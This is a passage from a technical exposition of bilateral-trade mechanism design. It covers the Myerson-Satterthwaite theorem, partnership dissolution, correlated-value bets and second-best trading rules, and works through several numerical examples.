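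In the uniform example, the VCG mechanism's loss ranges from zero when there is no trade, which happens half the time, to almost 1 when the seller's value is close to 0 and the buyer's is close to 1. Le and colleagues charge each trader an extra amount that depends only on the other trader's report. The buyer pays an extra max(1/2 − s, 0) − 1/8, and the seller receives max(b − 1/2, 0) − 1/8 less. These charges give neither trader a reason to misreport, because no trader can change its own charge. Both charges average zero, so they do not affect interim participation either.

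When s is 0 and b is 1, the buyer now pays 3/8 and the seller receives 5/8, which reduces the deficit from 1 to 1/4. Le and colleagues prove that the deficit never exceeds 1/4 under this rule, and that no efficient mechanism with dominant strategies and interim participation can guarantee a lower cap. For other priors on [0,1], the lowest possible cap is the integral of the smaller of 1 − F_B(t) and F_S(t). This equals the gains from trade in a large competitive market where buyers' values follow F_B and sellers' values follow F_S.

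| Efficient mechanism, uniform example | Honest reporting | Participation | Average deficit | Largest deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | Dominant strategy | Ex post | 1/6 | 1 |
| VCG with the added charges | Dominant strategy | Interim | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Expected-externality with a fixed subsidy | Bayesian | Interim | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Payoff equivalence makes the average deficit the same in every row. The designer reduces the largest deficit by weakening the guarantees to the traders. With the added charges, for example, a buyer with value 0.1 who meets a seller with value 0 gets the object but pays 3/8, and would withdraw if the rules allowed it.

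### Where the theorem stops

Myerson and Satterthwaite show with an example that the theorem needs positive density throughout both ranges. The seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and each value has probability 1/2. Trade is worthwhile only when a seller with value 1 meets a buyer with value 3. A fixed price of 2 produces this trade and no others, without a subsidy, and nobody has a reason to lie or stay out.

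The VCG test gives the wrong answer here. When the seller with value 1 meets the buyer with value 3, the buyer pays 1 and the seller receives 3. This happens a quarter of the time, so the VCG mechanism loses 1/2 on average. Yet a broker could charge this buyer 3 and pay this seller 1, earning 1/2 on average from the same trades. If the buyer's values filled the interval from 0 to 3, a buyer with value 3 could imitate one with value 1.1, who also trades with the seller but cannot be charged more than 1.1. Without such intermediate types, the buyer cannot tell this lie, so the designer can charge more than the VCG payment.

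Krishna and Perry give a similar example for auctions. One bidder's value is uniform on [0,3], while the other's is uniform on the two intervals [0,1] and [2,3]. The highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid, but the bidder with two intervals also pays an entry fee of 1/6 for any report in the upper one. With a value of 2, this bidder could avoid the fee only by reporting 1 or less, and would lose at least as much by winning less often. The seller therefore collects more than the VCG payments without changing the allocation. If the VCG mechanism has an expected surplus, the construction with lump sums still works despite gaps, so gaps make the test inconclusive only when the test fails.

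With finitely many values, the designer should instead use the budget inequality with the finite virtual values given earlier. Flesch, Schröder and Vermeulen also derive a necessary and sufficient condition for this case in *Implementable and ex-post IR rules in bilateral trading with discrete values*.

Myerson and Satterthwaite observe that adding any small positive density over the whole of both ranges to the two-point example makes the first best impossible again. If each trader's value comes from the original two points with probability 99% and from a uniform distribution over the trader's whole range with probability 1%, the subsidy formula shows that full efficiency would require a subsidy of about 0.497, which is as much as the first-best gains. A fixed price of 2 needs no subsidy and still achieves 99.7% of those gains. The subsidy needed to carry out every worthwhile trade, including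 very rare ones, can therefore be far larger than the loss from giving up a few of them.

The theorem assumes that the ranges of buyer and seller values overlap. If they do not, the first best can be reached. When the buyer's lowest possible value, b_min, is at least the seller's highest, s_max, any fixed price between the two gives trade every time. When the seller always values the object more than the buyer does, the efficient outcome is no trade. The theorem also assumes that one party owns the whole object and that the two values are independent. The first best can become feasible when ownership is shared or values are correlated.

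## Changing the conditions so that the first best can be reached

Ownership is often the easiest of the theorem's assumptions to change, because people can choose their shares when they start a business, buy a house together or write a joint-venture contract. A designer may also be able to change when people commit, or to exploit correlated values, attitudes to risk or uncertainty about the payments. Each change makes a different mechanism work but has drawbacks.

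### Shared ownership

In bilateral trade, each side knows in advance whether it will buy or sell, so it knows whether to understate or overstate its value. Two people who each own half of a business do not yet know who will buy out whom. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) showed that this uncertainty can make the first best feasible without a subsidy.

In the partnership model, partner i owns a share r_i of an asset, and the n shares add to 1. The partners' values for the whole asset are independent and have the same distribution F, with positive density throughout its range. A partner with value v who stays out keeps a share worth r_i·v. The first best gives the whole asset to the partner with the highest value, so a partner with value v gets it with probability G(v) = F(v)^(n−1).

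To find the worst-off type, suppose a partner's value rises slightly. The expected utility from taking part rises at the rate G(v), and the value of keeping the share rises at the rate r_i. The net benefit of taking part therefore falls as long as G(v) is below r_i and rises after that. It is lowest at the value v_i* for which

F(v_i*)^(n−1) = r_i

The worst-off type of partner i, with value v_i*, expects to end up with exactly the share it started with, so on average it neither buys nor sells. Partners with higher values expect to buy and would like to understate their values, while those with lower values expect to sell and would like to overstate them. At v_i* these incentives cancel out, so the mechanism need not pay this partner anything for honesty. With two equal partners and uniform values on [0,1], the worst-off type has value 1/2. As one partner's share approaches 1, that partner's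 worst-off value approaches 1 and the other's approaches 0, as in bilateral trade.

Since the worst-off type expects no change in its share, it takes part exactly when it expects to receive a non-negative amount of money. Under exact budget balance, honest reporting fixes the total that the n worst-off types can expect. Cramton and colleagues prove that the partners can reach the first best exactly when this total is at least zero:

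Σ_i [A_i − B_i] ≥ 0, where

A_i = ∫ (1 − F(u))·u·g(u) du, for u from v_i* to the highest value,

B_i = ∫ F(u)·u·g(u) du, for u from the lowest value to v_i*,

and g is the density of G.

For uniform values, F(u) = u and g(u) = (n − 1)u^(n−2). Multiplying out the brackets and collecting terms gives

A_i − B_i = ∫ u·g(u) du (from v_i* to 1) − ∫ u²·g(u) du (from 0 to 1)

= (n − 1)·[(1 − (v_i*)^n)/n − 1/(n + 1)]

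Here v_i* equals r_i^(1/(n−1)), so (v_i*)^n equals r_i^(n/(n−1)). Adding up over all partners, the condition becomes

Σ_i r_i^(n/(n−1)) ≤ n/(n + 1)

With two partners, the squares of the shares must add up to at most 2/3. This holds as long as the larger share is at most (1 + 1/√3)/2, or about 79%.

The expected gain from dissolving a two-person partnership is 1/6 whatever the shares, because the higher of two uniform values averages 2/3 and the partners' shares are together worth 1/2 on average. Ownership affects only how much of this gain the partners need as an incentive for honesty and participation:

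| Larger share | Worst-off values | Expected surplus after efficient dissolution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.083 |
| 60% | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.073 |
| 70% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.043 |
| 79% | 0.79 and 0.21 | about 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.077 |
| 100% | 1 and 0 | −0.167 |

The last row is the bilateral-trade deficit of 1/6.

Equal shares permit the first best for every common distribution F, while sole ownership never does. If two divisions of ownership permit it, so does any average of them. When values are uniformly distributed, the fraction of all possible divisions that permit the first best rises from 58% with two partners to 93% with four and 99% with six. The largest share one partner can hold without ruling out the first best rises more slowly, to 82% with 20 partners and 88% with 200.

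Cramton and colleagues use the result to criticise lotteries. The US Federal Communications Commission had proposed to allocate cellular-telephone licences by lottery, which would have made each winner a sole owner. With a sole owner, even resale would not always move the licence to the applicant who valued it most. But an equal chance of winning is much like an equal share, so the applicants could do better by pooling their claims and dividing the licence as partners.

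### Bidding for the partnership

Instead of reporting values to a coordinator, the partners can play the bidding game of Cramton and colleagues, in which they submit sealed bids and the highest bidder gets the asset. Each partner pays its own bid minus the average of the other partners' bids, so payments add up to zero. Before the bidding, partners with small shares compensate those with large ones, because the bidding rules are the same for everyone, whatever their share. These side-payments depend on the shares and on F but not on the bids. The game reaches the first best whenever any mechanism can do so.

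For two partners with uniform values, the equilibrium bid is v²/2. The net payment from the first partner to the second is therefore (v_1² − v_2²)/2, the same as in the expected-externality mechanism. With shares of 70% and 30%, the partner with 30% first pays the other 0.10. Each partner's worst-off type then expects to gain about 0.02, so every type takes part.

This guarantee covers only expected payoffs. Suppose the 70% owner values the asset at 0.6 and the 30% owner values it at 0.8. They bid 0.18 and 0.32, so the 30% owner gets the asset. The 70% owner receives 0.14 from the bidding and 0.10 from the side-payment. This total of 0.24 is less than the 0.42 its share is worth to it, so it would withdraw at this point if it could.

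The game has other drawbacks. With three or more partners, a losing bidder may have to pay, and a group of partners can save money by submitting only one serious bid. The designer must also know F to set the side-payments. Cramton and colleagues therefore consider a simpler auction in which the highest bidder pays each of the others 1/n of a price set between the two highest bids. It needs no side-payments and works for equal partners whatever F is. However, large shareholders refuse to take part unless shares are close to equal. When F is uniform, no share can exceed 57.7% with two partners, or 5.54% with 20.

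Many two-person partnerships instead use a buy-sell clause, under which one partner names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it. The partner naming the price generally has reason to name one that differs from their own value for the asset. If the other partner's value lies between that price and the first partner's value, the asset goes to the partner who values it less. A neutral mediator may also be essential, since *Delegated Contracting* (2025) shows that no partnership can reach the first best if the designer must let one partner contract with the other instead of mediating directly.

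### Unequal partners

Equal shares are no longer the best choice when one partner is likely to value the asset more. Loertscher and Wasser (2019), in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships*, derive the shares that leave the largest surplus under efficient dissolution, extending earlier private-value results by Che and by Figueroa and Skreta. With private values, partner i's share should be

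r_i = the product of F_j(Y) over all other partners j

where Y is the number that makes the shares add up to 1.

Every partner's worst-off type then has the same value, Y. To see why this is best, suppose the first partner's worst-off type has a higher value than the second's. Moving a small share from the first partner to the second reduces what the first's worst-off type could get by staying out. It raises what the second's could get by less, so more money is left to balance the budget.

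For example, suppose one partner's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's has the distribution function v², which makes high values more likely. Then Y + Y² = 1, so Y is about 0.618, and the stronger partner should own 61.8% of the asset. Efficient dissolution leaves an expected surplus of 0.068 with these shares and 0.056 with equal shares.

This advice applies to a designer who wants the first best. Loertscher and Wasser find that if the designer also wants to raise revenue, it may be optimal for weaker partners to own more, or even for a single weak partner to own everything. They compare this with start-ups whose founders plan to sell to a large company that initially holds no shares. They also note that when one partner's information affects what the asset is worth to the others, the first best may be impossible under any division of ownership.

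### When the partners own two assets

Figueroa and Skreta show that whether two people who own one asset each are as well placed as two equal partners to reach the first best depends on whether the assets are complements or substitutes. In their model, each person has separate private values for asset A, asset B and the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the two separate values combined, and substitutes if it is worth less.

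| | One person owns both assets | Each person owns one asset |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | No distribution permits the first best | Some distributions permit it |
| Substitutes | Some distributions permit it | No distribution permits it |

To illustrate the case of complements with divided ownership, suppose two people own one asset each. Neither asset alone is worth more than 1 to either person, but the pair is worth at least 2 to each. A broker can auction the pair and charge the winner the loser's bid. This raises at least 2, enough to pay each owner 1 for their asset. Both are willing to take part, and the person who values the pair more gets it.

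With substitutes, divided ownership fails because each owner's worst-off type puts the highest possible value on its own asset and none on the other. This type can therefore only sell its own asset and buy the other, unlike the worst-off partner in a jointly owned business. If the two assets are identical, a person who values one highly also values the other highly. The worst-off types can then lie in the middle of the range of values, and Figueroa and Skreta find that divided ownership can work even for substitutes.

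Their possibility result for substitutes with a single owner holds only if the two assets can be worth less together than one of them alone. This is unusual, but it can happen when patents carry maintenance fees or licences carry legal obligations. The owner may then gain by giving up one asset, and so needs little compensation to take part. The result would not hold if the owner could discard an unwanted asset at no cost.

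### Committing before anyone knows their value

A designer who can reach the traders before they learn their values can charge each of them an entry fee based on the average gain from taking part. In the uniform bilateral-trade example, a fee of 1/12 from each trader covers the VCG mechanism's average deficit of 1/6 and leaves each with an expected gain of 1/12.

The fee must be non-refundable, and the traders must pay it before they learn their values, because buyers with low values and sellers with high ones would refuse to pay it later. Once they have paid, nobody has a reason to leave, because the VCG mechanism itself never makes a trader worse off. Someone must also bear the remaining risk, since the deficit on a single trade can far exceed the two fees.

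Le and colleagues prove that partnerships whose members share a distribution F can avoid this risk. Under ex ante participation, such a partnership can reach the first best in dominant strategies without a deficit, whatever the initial shares. In the bilateral example, the designer can do this by keeping the extra charges that limited the largest deficit, max(1/2 − s, 0) for the buyer and max(b − 1/2, 0) for the seller, but no longer subtracting 1/8 from each. Whenever b exceeds s, the two charges add up to at least b − s, so they always cover the VCG deficit.

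Each charge averages 1/8, so each trader still expects to gain 1/24 and will sign in advance. But together they expect only half of the total gain of 1/6, and the broker keeps the other half. The entry fee leaves the whole gain with the traders, but the broker may lose money. The expected-externality mechanism also leaves them the whole gain and protects the broker from loss, but truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy.

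### Side bets when values are correlated

When values are correlated, a person's own value is evidence about other people's, so people with different values will disagree about the odds of a bet on somebody else's report. The designer can use this disagreement to recover information rents. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) gives an example with two people who must decide whether to pay for a shared project. Each values it at 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the values are independent and the project costs between 2/3 and 1, the two cannot always build it when they should.

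Now suppose each person believes the other has the same value as their own with probability 2/3, and the project costs 0.9. Neeman starts with a Groves mechanism that builds the project whenever at least one person values it. A person with the high value expects to gain 0.57, but one with the low value expects to lose 0.17 and so would refuse to take part.

The designer then adds a bet. Each person receives 0.9 if the other reports a low value and pays 1.3 if the other reports a high one. A low-value person thinks the other will report a low value with probability 2/3, and so expects to gain 2/3 × 0.9 − 1/3 × 1.3 = 0.17 from the bet. A high-value person thinks this probability is 1/3, and so expects to lose money, with an expected payoff of 1/3 × 0.9 − 2/3 × 1.3 = −0.57. Both types now expect zero from the whole mechanism. The bet doesn't change the incentive to report honestly, because nobody's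 report affects their own bet. On average, the mechanism collects 0.4 more than the project costs, and the designer can return this surplus in equal lump sums.

Crémer and McLean (1988) developed bets of this kind for auctions, and McAfee and Reny (1992) applied them more widely. Garratt and Pycia (2015) report in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that McAfee and Reny brought bilateral trade as close to the first best as desired, under an assumption about the shape of the distributions. Taken literally, these results mean that private information hardly matters whenever values are even slightly correlated. McAfee and Reny thought the results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm".

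The most practical objection is the size of the bets. The weaker the correlation, the less the two types disagree about the odds, and the higher the stakes must be to separate them. If the probability of matching values in Neeman's example were 51% instead of 67%, the stakes would have to be about 17 times as large to create the same difference in expected payoffs between the types, even though the project would still be worth no more than 1 to either person. People who dislike risk would demand compensation for such a bet, and those with little money could not pay if they lost. Neeman cites work by Robert showing that either problem prevents auction designers from recovering all information rents when values are nearly independent. Laffont and Martimort reached a similar conclusion for agents who can collude, and collusion is tempting when so much money depends on other people's reports.

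Neeman adds that the designer must be able to infer people's values from their beliefs. Some people with the low value may hold the same beliefs as those with the high value, perhaps because they know that others like the project although they do not. These two types agree about the odds of every bet, so the designer cannot use bets to tell them apart. When both people reveal the optimistic belief, their values are independent given what the designer has learned, and each again has a reason to understate their value. The loss is small if such people are rare. But in Neeman's model with many participants, the probability of building the project falls to zero as the number of participants grows, even when building it would be efficient.

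Correlation therefore helps most when it is strong, the parties can afford large losses, and the designer knows what each type believes. A designer who gets the beliefs wrong may offer a bet that some types refuse.

### When money is worth more to one side

The results so far assume that an extra unit of money is worth the same to everyone. But a person who has just acquired a house may value extra money more than somebody without a house, because they need to furnish it, and a rich person may offer more for the same house than a poor person. Garratt and Pycia show that such wealth effects can make efficient trade possible with independent values and no subsidy.

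In the simplest example, a person with money m and type θ has utility m without the object and (1 + θ)m with it, so owning the object makes money more valuable. The mechanism requires no reports. It pools the two parties' money and holds a lottery whose winner gets the object and all the money. Each party's chance of winning equals its share of the pooled money.

Suppose the buyer and seller each have 1 unit of money and a type of 0.5. The seller's utility without trade is 1.5. In an ordinary sale, the seller would need a price of at least 0.5, but a buyer who paid that much would have utility of at most 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is less than the 1 from not trading, so no fixed price works. In the lottery, each has an even chance of getting both the object and all 2 units of money, which gives an expected utility of 1/2 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5. The buyer gains 0.5 and the seller breaks even. The seller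 never gains from this mechanism, whatever the types or endowments.

When utility is not linear in money, adding up the two parties' values no longer identifies the best allocation. Garratt and Pycia instead call an outcome efficient if no alternative, including other lotteries, raises one party's expected utility without lowering the other's. They judge efficiency as if the types were known but before the lottery takes place, as they explain in an earlier version of the paper (Garratt and Pycia 2014). A lottery can therefore be efficient even though it sometimes leaves the object with the person of lower type, which would be a failure to reach the first best under the definition used for the theorem.

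The general result assumes that the parties are risk-averse, that they are willing to pay more for the object as they become richer, and that a person's type affects the usefulness of the object more than that of money. For every initial distribution of money except possibly one, an efficient mechanism exists if the types do not affect utility too much. Some of these cases are simple, because when there is little private information, everyone may already know that no trade, or one fixed contract, is efficient. The harder cases require lotteries whose odds depend on the types the parties report.

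Unlike the bets on correlated values, the lotteries never require more money than the parties have. However, the conditions become harder to meet as utility gets closer to linear. Garratt and Pycia therefore emphasise in a later version that efficient trade is possible when risk aversion or wealth effects are large enough. For a small purchase, where losing the money would hardly affect either party, the original impossibility theorem is still the better guide.

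### Leaving the payment rule uncertain

Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, proposes changing what people know about the payments in mechanisms that collect a surplus the operator may not keep. For example, a clearing house's charter might forbid it to retain revenue. An ordinary refund could spoil the incentive to be honest.

Take a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1. The highest bidder wins and pays 6, which leaves a surplus of 6. Odahara's designer announces two payment rules in advance and selects one after the bidding by a procedure that ignores the bids:

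| | Ordinary auction | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 pays | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 pays | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 pays | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The bidders know both rules but not how likely each one is. Odahara assumes that they judge every bid by the worst payment it could bring. Rule A is worse for bidder 1, and rule B is worse for the other two. Since the worst payment always equals the payment in the ordinary auction, bidding honestly remains a dominant strategy by this standard. The budget balances exactly under either rule.

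The method depends on this extreme caution. Bidder 2 could raise its bid from 6 to 8 and still lose, but its refund under rule A would rise from 3 to 4, so a bidder who gave rule A any positive probability would profit from the lie. The bidders must also be unable to learn the probabilities or insure themselves against the choice of rule. If they know that each rule will be used with at least a certain frequency, the designer must make the payments more extreme. In one version of the example with three rules, the winner may have to pay 14 for an object worth 9. If they know the exact probabilities, the method works only for payments that already balance.

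Odahara's main results also apply only to mechanisms that never run a deficit, so they do not solve the bilateral-trade problem. Odahara cites two papers that bring ambiguity closer to that problem. Wolitzky (2016) characterises efficient bilateral trade when cautious traders know little about each other's values. Guo (2019) uses uncertain payments to create incentives for efficiency, but the method requires that people's beliefs reveal their values. Neeman questioned this condition, and the standard case of independent private values does not meet it.

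## Deriving the second-best trading rule

A designer who cannot change ownership, timing or information has to give up some worthwhile trades. Each trade adds to total gains, but most also use up money because they raise the information rents of other types. The second-best rule keeps the trades that create the most gain per unit of money used.

### The programme and its Lagrangian

The designer chooses q to maximise expected gains, E[(b − s)q(s,b)], subject to

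- the budget inequality, Λ(q) = E[(φ(b) − ψ(s))q(s,b)] ≥ 0, where φ and ψ are the virtual value and virtual cost, and
- monotonicity, which means that Q_S is weakly decreasing and Q_B weakly increasing.

It is easiest to leave monotonicity aside at first and check it at the end. Let h(s,b) stand for the rents that a trade creates:

h(s,b) = (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) + F_S(s)/f_S(s)

A trade between a seller with value s and a buyer with value b then creates a gain of b − s and adds b − s − h(s,b) to the budget. If the gain exceeds h, the trade brings in money and should go ahead. If b is below s, the trade reduces both total gains and the budget, so it should not. When the gain is positive but smaller than h, the trade is worthwhile but loses money. The trades that bring in money can fund some of these trades, but not all of them.

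Myerson and Satterthwaite solve this problem by putting a price λ ≥ 0 on the budget and adding it to the objective:

E[(b − s)q(s,b)] + λE[(φ(b) − ψ(s))q(s,b)]

This is the Lagrangian. Collecting the terms in b and s, and writing a = λ/(1 + λ), turns it into

(1 + λ)·E[(φ_a(b) − ψ_a(s))·q(s,b)], where

φ_a(b) = b − a(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) and

ψ_a(s) = s + aF_S(s)/f_S(s).

The expectation is largest if q is 1 whenever the bracket is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. The rule is therefore to trade when

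b − a(1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) ≥ s + aF_S(s)/f_S(s)

or, equivalently, when b − s ≥ a·h(s,b). The number a is the fraction of the rents that the gain from a trade must cover.

Suppose that for some a this rule satisfies monotonicity and has a budget of exactly zero. Any other feasible rule has a budget of at least zero, so its expected gains are no larger than its Lagrangian. The other rule's Lagrangian is in turn no larger than this rule's Lagrangian, which equals this rule's expected gains because its budget is zero. This rule is therefore the second best.

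### Finding the right value of a

The rule ignores rents when a = 0, which gives the first best. With a = 1, a trade's gain must cover all of its rents, so only trades that bring in money go ahead and the budget surplus is as large as possible. When the first best cannot be achieved, the second best uses a value of a between 0 and 1.

A suitable a exists if φ and ψ are increasing. In that case φ_a and ψ_a are increasing too, so buyers with higher values trade more often, sellers with higher values trade less often, and monotonicity holds for every a. At a = 0 the budget is negative, by the impossibility theorem. At a = 1 it is positive, because no trade reduces it, and a trade between the highest-value buyer and the lowest-value seller creates no rents, so it adds its full gain to the budget. As a rises from 0 to 1, the rule drops only trades whose gain is less than h, each of which lowers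 the budget. The budget therefore rises continuously with a and equals zero for some a between 0 and 1.

For any λ, even a wrong guess, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on second-best gains, because a feasible rule's Lagrangian is at least as large as its gains. An analyst can therefore bound the gains any bargaining procedure could achieve without first solving for the optimal rule. Liu and colleagues show that, with finitely many types, the lowest of these bounds equals the second-best gains.

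### The uniform example

When s and b are uniform on [0,1], φ_a(b) = (1 + a)b − a and ψ_a(s) = (1 + a)s. The rule becomes

b − s ≥ a/(1 + a)

so trade requires a fixed gap between the two values, which we can call g. The gap is constant because the rents here are 1 − b + s, which depends only on the difference between the values.

The earlier budget inequality requires b to exceed s by 1/2 on average when trade occurs. The probability that b − s is at least g is (1 − g)²/2, and when it is, the average difference is (1 + 2g)/3. Setting this average equal to 1/2 gives g = 1/4, so a = 1/3 and λ = 1/2. The buyer and seller therefore trade when b exceeds s by at least 1/4.

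Trade then has probability 9/32. Multiplying by the average difference of 1/2 gives expected gains of 9/64, which is 27/32 of the first-best gains of 1/6, or about 84%. The rule gives up 44% of worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gains, because the trades it drops are worth little. The table shows the effect of choosing other gaps:

| Required gap | a | Probability of trade | Expected gains | Budget surplus |
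|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first best) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| 1/8 | 1/7 | 0.383 | 0.160 | −0.064 |
| 1/4 (second best) | 1/3 | 0.281 | 0.141 | 0 |
| 3/8 | 3/5 | 0.195 | 0.114 | 0.033 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 |

One payment scheme that supports the second-best rule sets a price of (s + b + 1/2)/3 when there is trade and no payment otherwise. This price always lies between s and b, so neither side loses by trading. Each side does best on average by reporting its value honestly. A buyer who slightly understates b gets a lower price from every seller they still trade with, but misses trades with sellers whose values are just under b − 1/4. At the true value, these two effects cancel. Myerson and Satterthwaite derive this price from a game of simultaneous offers, which the next section examines.

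Since the multiplier λ is 1/2, a small outside subsidy would raise expected gains from trade by half its amount. The gain per dollar falls as the subsidy grows, and the full subsidy of 1/6 needed for the first best raises gains by only 5/192, or about 16 cents per dollar. The traders also keep the subsidy itself. But if taxation costs the economy more than 50 cents for each dollar raised, as Vickrey's concern about public funds suggests it might, even the first dollar of subsidy causes a net loss.

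The gap of 1/4 depends on the prior. If the buyer's value is instead uniform on [1/2, 3/2], the same steps give a gap of about 0.36. Although this gap is larger, a smaller share of the first-best gains is lost, and the second best achieves 91% of them, because most pairs now have values far enough apart to trade.

### A broker who wants a profit

The budget surplus can also be the objective. Suppose the buyer and seller can trade only through a broker who sets the rules and keeps any surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, if φ and ψ are increasing, the broker earns most by allowing trade exactly when φ(b) ≥ ψ(s), which is the rule with a = 1.

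In the uniform example, the broker requires a gap of at least 1/2 between b and s. The broker can offer to sell to the buyer at s + 1/2 and to buy from the seller at b − 1/2, with trade occurring only if both accept. For example, if s is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.7, the seller gets 0.3, and the broker keeps 0.4. Neither trader has a reason to lie, because their own report does not affect the price they face.

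The broker earns 1/24 on average. Total gains fall to 1/12, and the buyer and seller keep only half. Their combined payoff is 0.042, down from 0.141 in the second best, and the broker gains less than half of the 0.099 they lose. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a broker must restrict trade to make a profit. A platform that charges for access can therefore cause more inefficiency than private information alone would require.

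### Ironing

The solution so far assumes that φ and ψ are increasing. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that this holds for a very wide class of distributions, but it can fail, for example when the buyer's value is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Each trade with a value-2 buyer adds a lot to total rent because it raises the rent of the value-3 buyers, who are four times as common. With a = 1/2, the virtual value formula for finitely many types gives a φ_a of 0.5 for value 1, 0 for value 2, and 3 for value 3. The rule would then let value-1 buyers trade with more sellers than value-2 buyers, which violates monotonicity.

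Ironing deals with this by treating the two types alike. The designer replaces their separate scores with the average, weighted by how common each type is:

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0)/0.6 ≈ 0.42

Both types now trade with sellers whose ψ_a is at most 0.42. The average is the right score because monotonicity prevents the designer from favouring value-1 buyers over value-2 buyers. The best remaining choice is to give both the same chance of trading, so only their combined effect on gains and the budget matters. With more types, the designer keeps merging neighbouring groups until the scores no longer fall as values rise. The seller's side works the same way.

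Irregular distributions occur in practice. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated used-car dealers' values from auction and bargaining records and found that φ and ψ were not increasing. The standard solution did not apply, so Larsen imposed the incentive constraints numerically.

Shared ownership makes ironing necessary even when values are uniform. Cramton and colleagues showed that two partners with uniform values cannot reach the first best if one owns more than about 79%. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) derives the second best for such cases. The designer scores partners with low values, who expect to sell, by their virtual cost, and those with high values, who expect to buy, by their virtual value. A partner's score therefore drops suddenly at the worst-off type, where the lower virtual value replaces the virtual cost.

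Ironing replaces this drop with a block of types that the designer treats alike. For example, if the shares are 90% and 10%, a middle range of the larger owner's types gets the asset whenever the other partner's value is below 0.9. These types expect to keep the 90% they already own. When both values are low or both are high, the two partners' scores contain the same correction, and the asset goes to whoever values it more. The rule distorts trade only in other cases, and by less than with a single owner.

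The best trading rule depends on which types are worst off, which in turn depends on the trading rule, so Loertscher and Marx solve for both together.

### A finite example solved by hand

With finitely many types, the budget jumps as a rises, because the rule drops a whole group of trades at once. The budget may therefore not be exactly zero at any value of a. Liu and colleagues prove that the designer never needs more than a lottery between two rules that both maximise the Lagrangian for the same λ.

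*Withholding and Damage in Bayesian Trade Mechanisms* (Manea and Maskin, 2022) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The seller's value is s1 or 3, where s1 lies between 0 and 1, and the buyer's value is 1 or 4. Each value has probability 1/2. In the first best, every pair trades except the buyer with value 1 and the seller with value 3.

The finite formulas give φ(4) = 4, φ(1) = −2, ψ(s1) = s1 and ψ(3) = 6 − s1. Each pair then has the following effects:

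| Buyer | Seller | Gain from trade | Effect on budget | Gain if s1 = 0.5 | Effect on budget if s1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | s1 | 4 − s1 | 4 − s1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −(2 − s1) | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | s1 | 1 − s1 | −(2 + s1) | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −(8 − s1) | −2 | −7.5 |

Adding the budget effects of the first three pairs and multiplying by 1/4 gives an expected budget of −s1/4, a small deficit that rules out the first best. Manea and Maskin reach the same conclusion by adding up rents. A buyer with value 4 must expect a rent of at least 3/2, and a seller with value s1 must expect at least (3 − s1)/2. The expected total of these rents is at least (6 − s1)/4, but first-best trade creates an expected surplus of only (6 − 2s1)/4.

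Only two worthwhile trades use up money: the one between the value-4 buyer and the value-3 seller, and the one between the value-1 buyer and the low-value seller. When s1 is 0.5, cutting the first gives up 1/1.5 = 0.67 of gain for each unit of money saved, while cutting the second gives up 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. Cutting the second gives up less gain per unit saved for every s1 between 0 and 1, because that trade creates little value and gives value-4 buyers a strong reason to claim that their value is 1.

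Cutting this trade completely would save more than necessary and leave an expected surplus of 1/2. The designer therefore lets the pair trade with some probability x. The budget balances when

4 − s1 − (2 − s1) − (2 + s1)x = 0

so x = 2/(2 + s1). When s1 is 0.5, the pair trades 80% of the time. Expected gains are then 1.225, compared with 1.25 in the first best.

At a = (1 − s1)/3, the score φ_a(1) equals ψ_a(s1), so the Lagrangian is the same whether or not this pair trades. A fractional probability can therefore be optimal, and the designer can choose the one that balances the budget. Without lotteries, the designer in this example would have to give up the trade entirely, and expected gains would be only 1.125.

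### Withholding or damaging the good

The solution assumes that any money the buyer pays goes to the seller, and that the object always ends up with one of them. A designer with more freedom could burn some of the money, destroy the object or reduce its value. Such waste can sometimes improve incentives. Manea and Maskin give the example of a seller who has no use for an object and faces a buyer whose value is equally likely to be 3 or 7. The most profitable price is 7, which excludes the buyer with value 3. If damage reduced the higher value from 7 to 5, the seller would lower the price to 3 and sell to both types. Expected total value would rise from 3.5 to 4.

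The seller in this example maximises profit. For a designer who maximises total value, Manea and Maskin prove that most kinds of waste never help when there are finitely many types. Burning money does not help because the designer could instead return it to the buyer as a lump sum without affecting incentives. Withholding the object from both traders or reducing its value to the buyer does not help either.

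These results depend on Bayesian incentive compatibility. Manea and Maskin note that burning money and withholding goods can raise welfare in some allocation problems if the designer requires dominant-strategy incentive compatibility and allows no deficit for any set of reports.

Damaging the object for the seller can raise total value. In the example above, suppose s1 is 0.4. The low-value seller then keeps the object in 1/24 of all cases even though the buyer values it at 1. If the designer reduces this seller's value to 0, the budget shortfall of s1/4 disappears, and the seller always sells. Total value, including the value of the object to a seller who keeps it, rises from 2.975 to 3. The low-value seller's expected payoff falls from 1.7 to 1.5, but the value-4 buyer's rises by more, from 1.25 to 1.5. The seller would still agree to the damage if refusing meant keeping the undamaged object,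 which the seller values at only 0.4.

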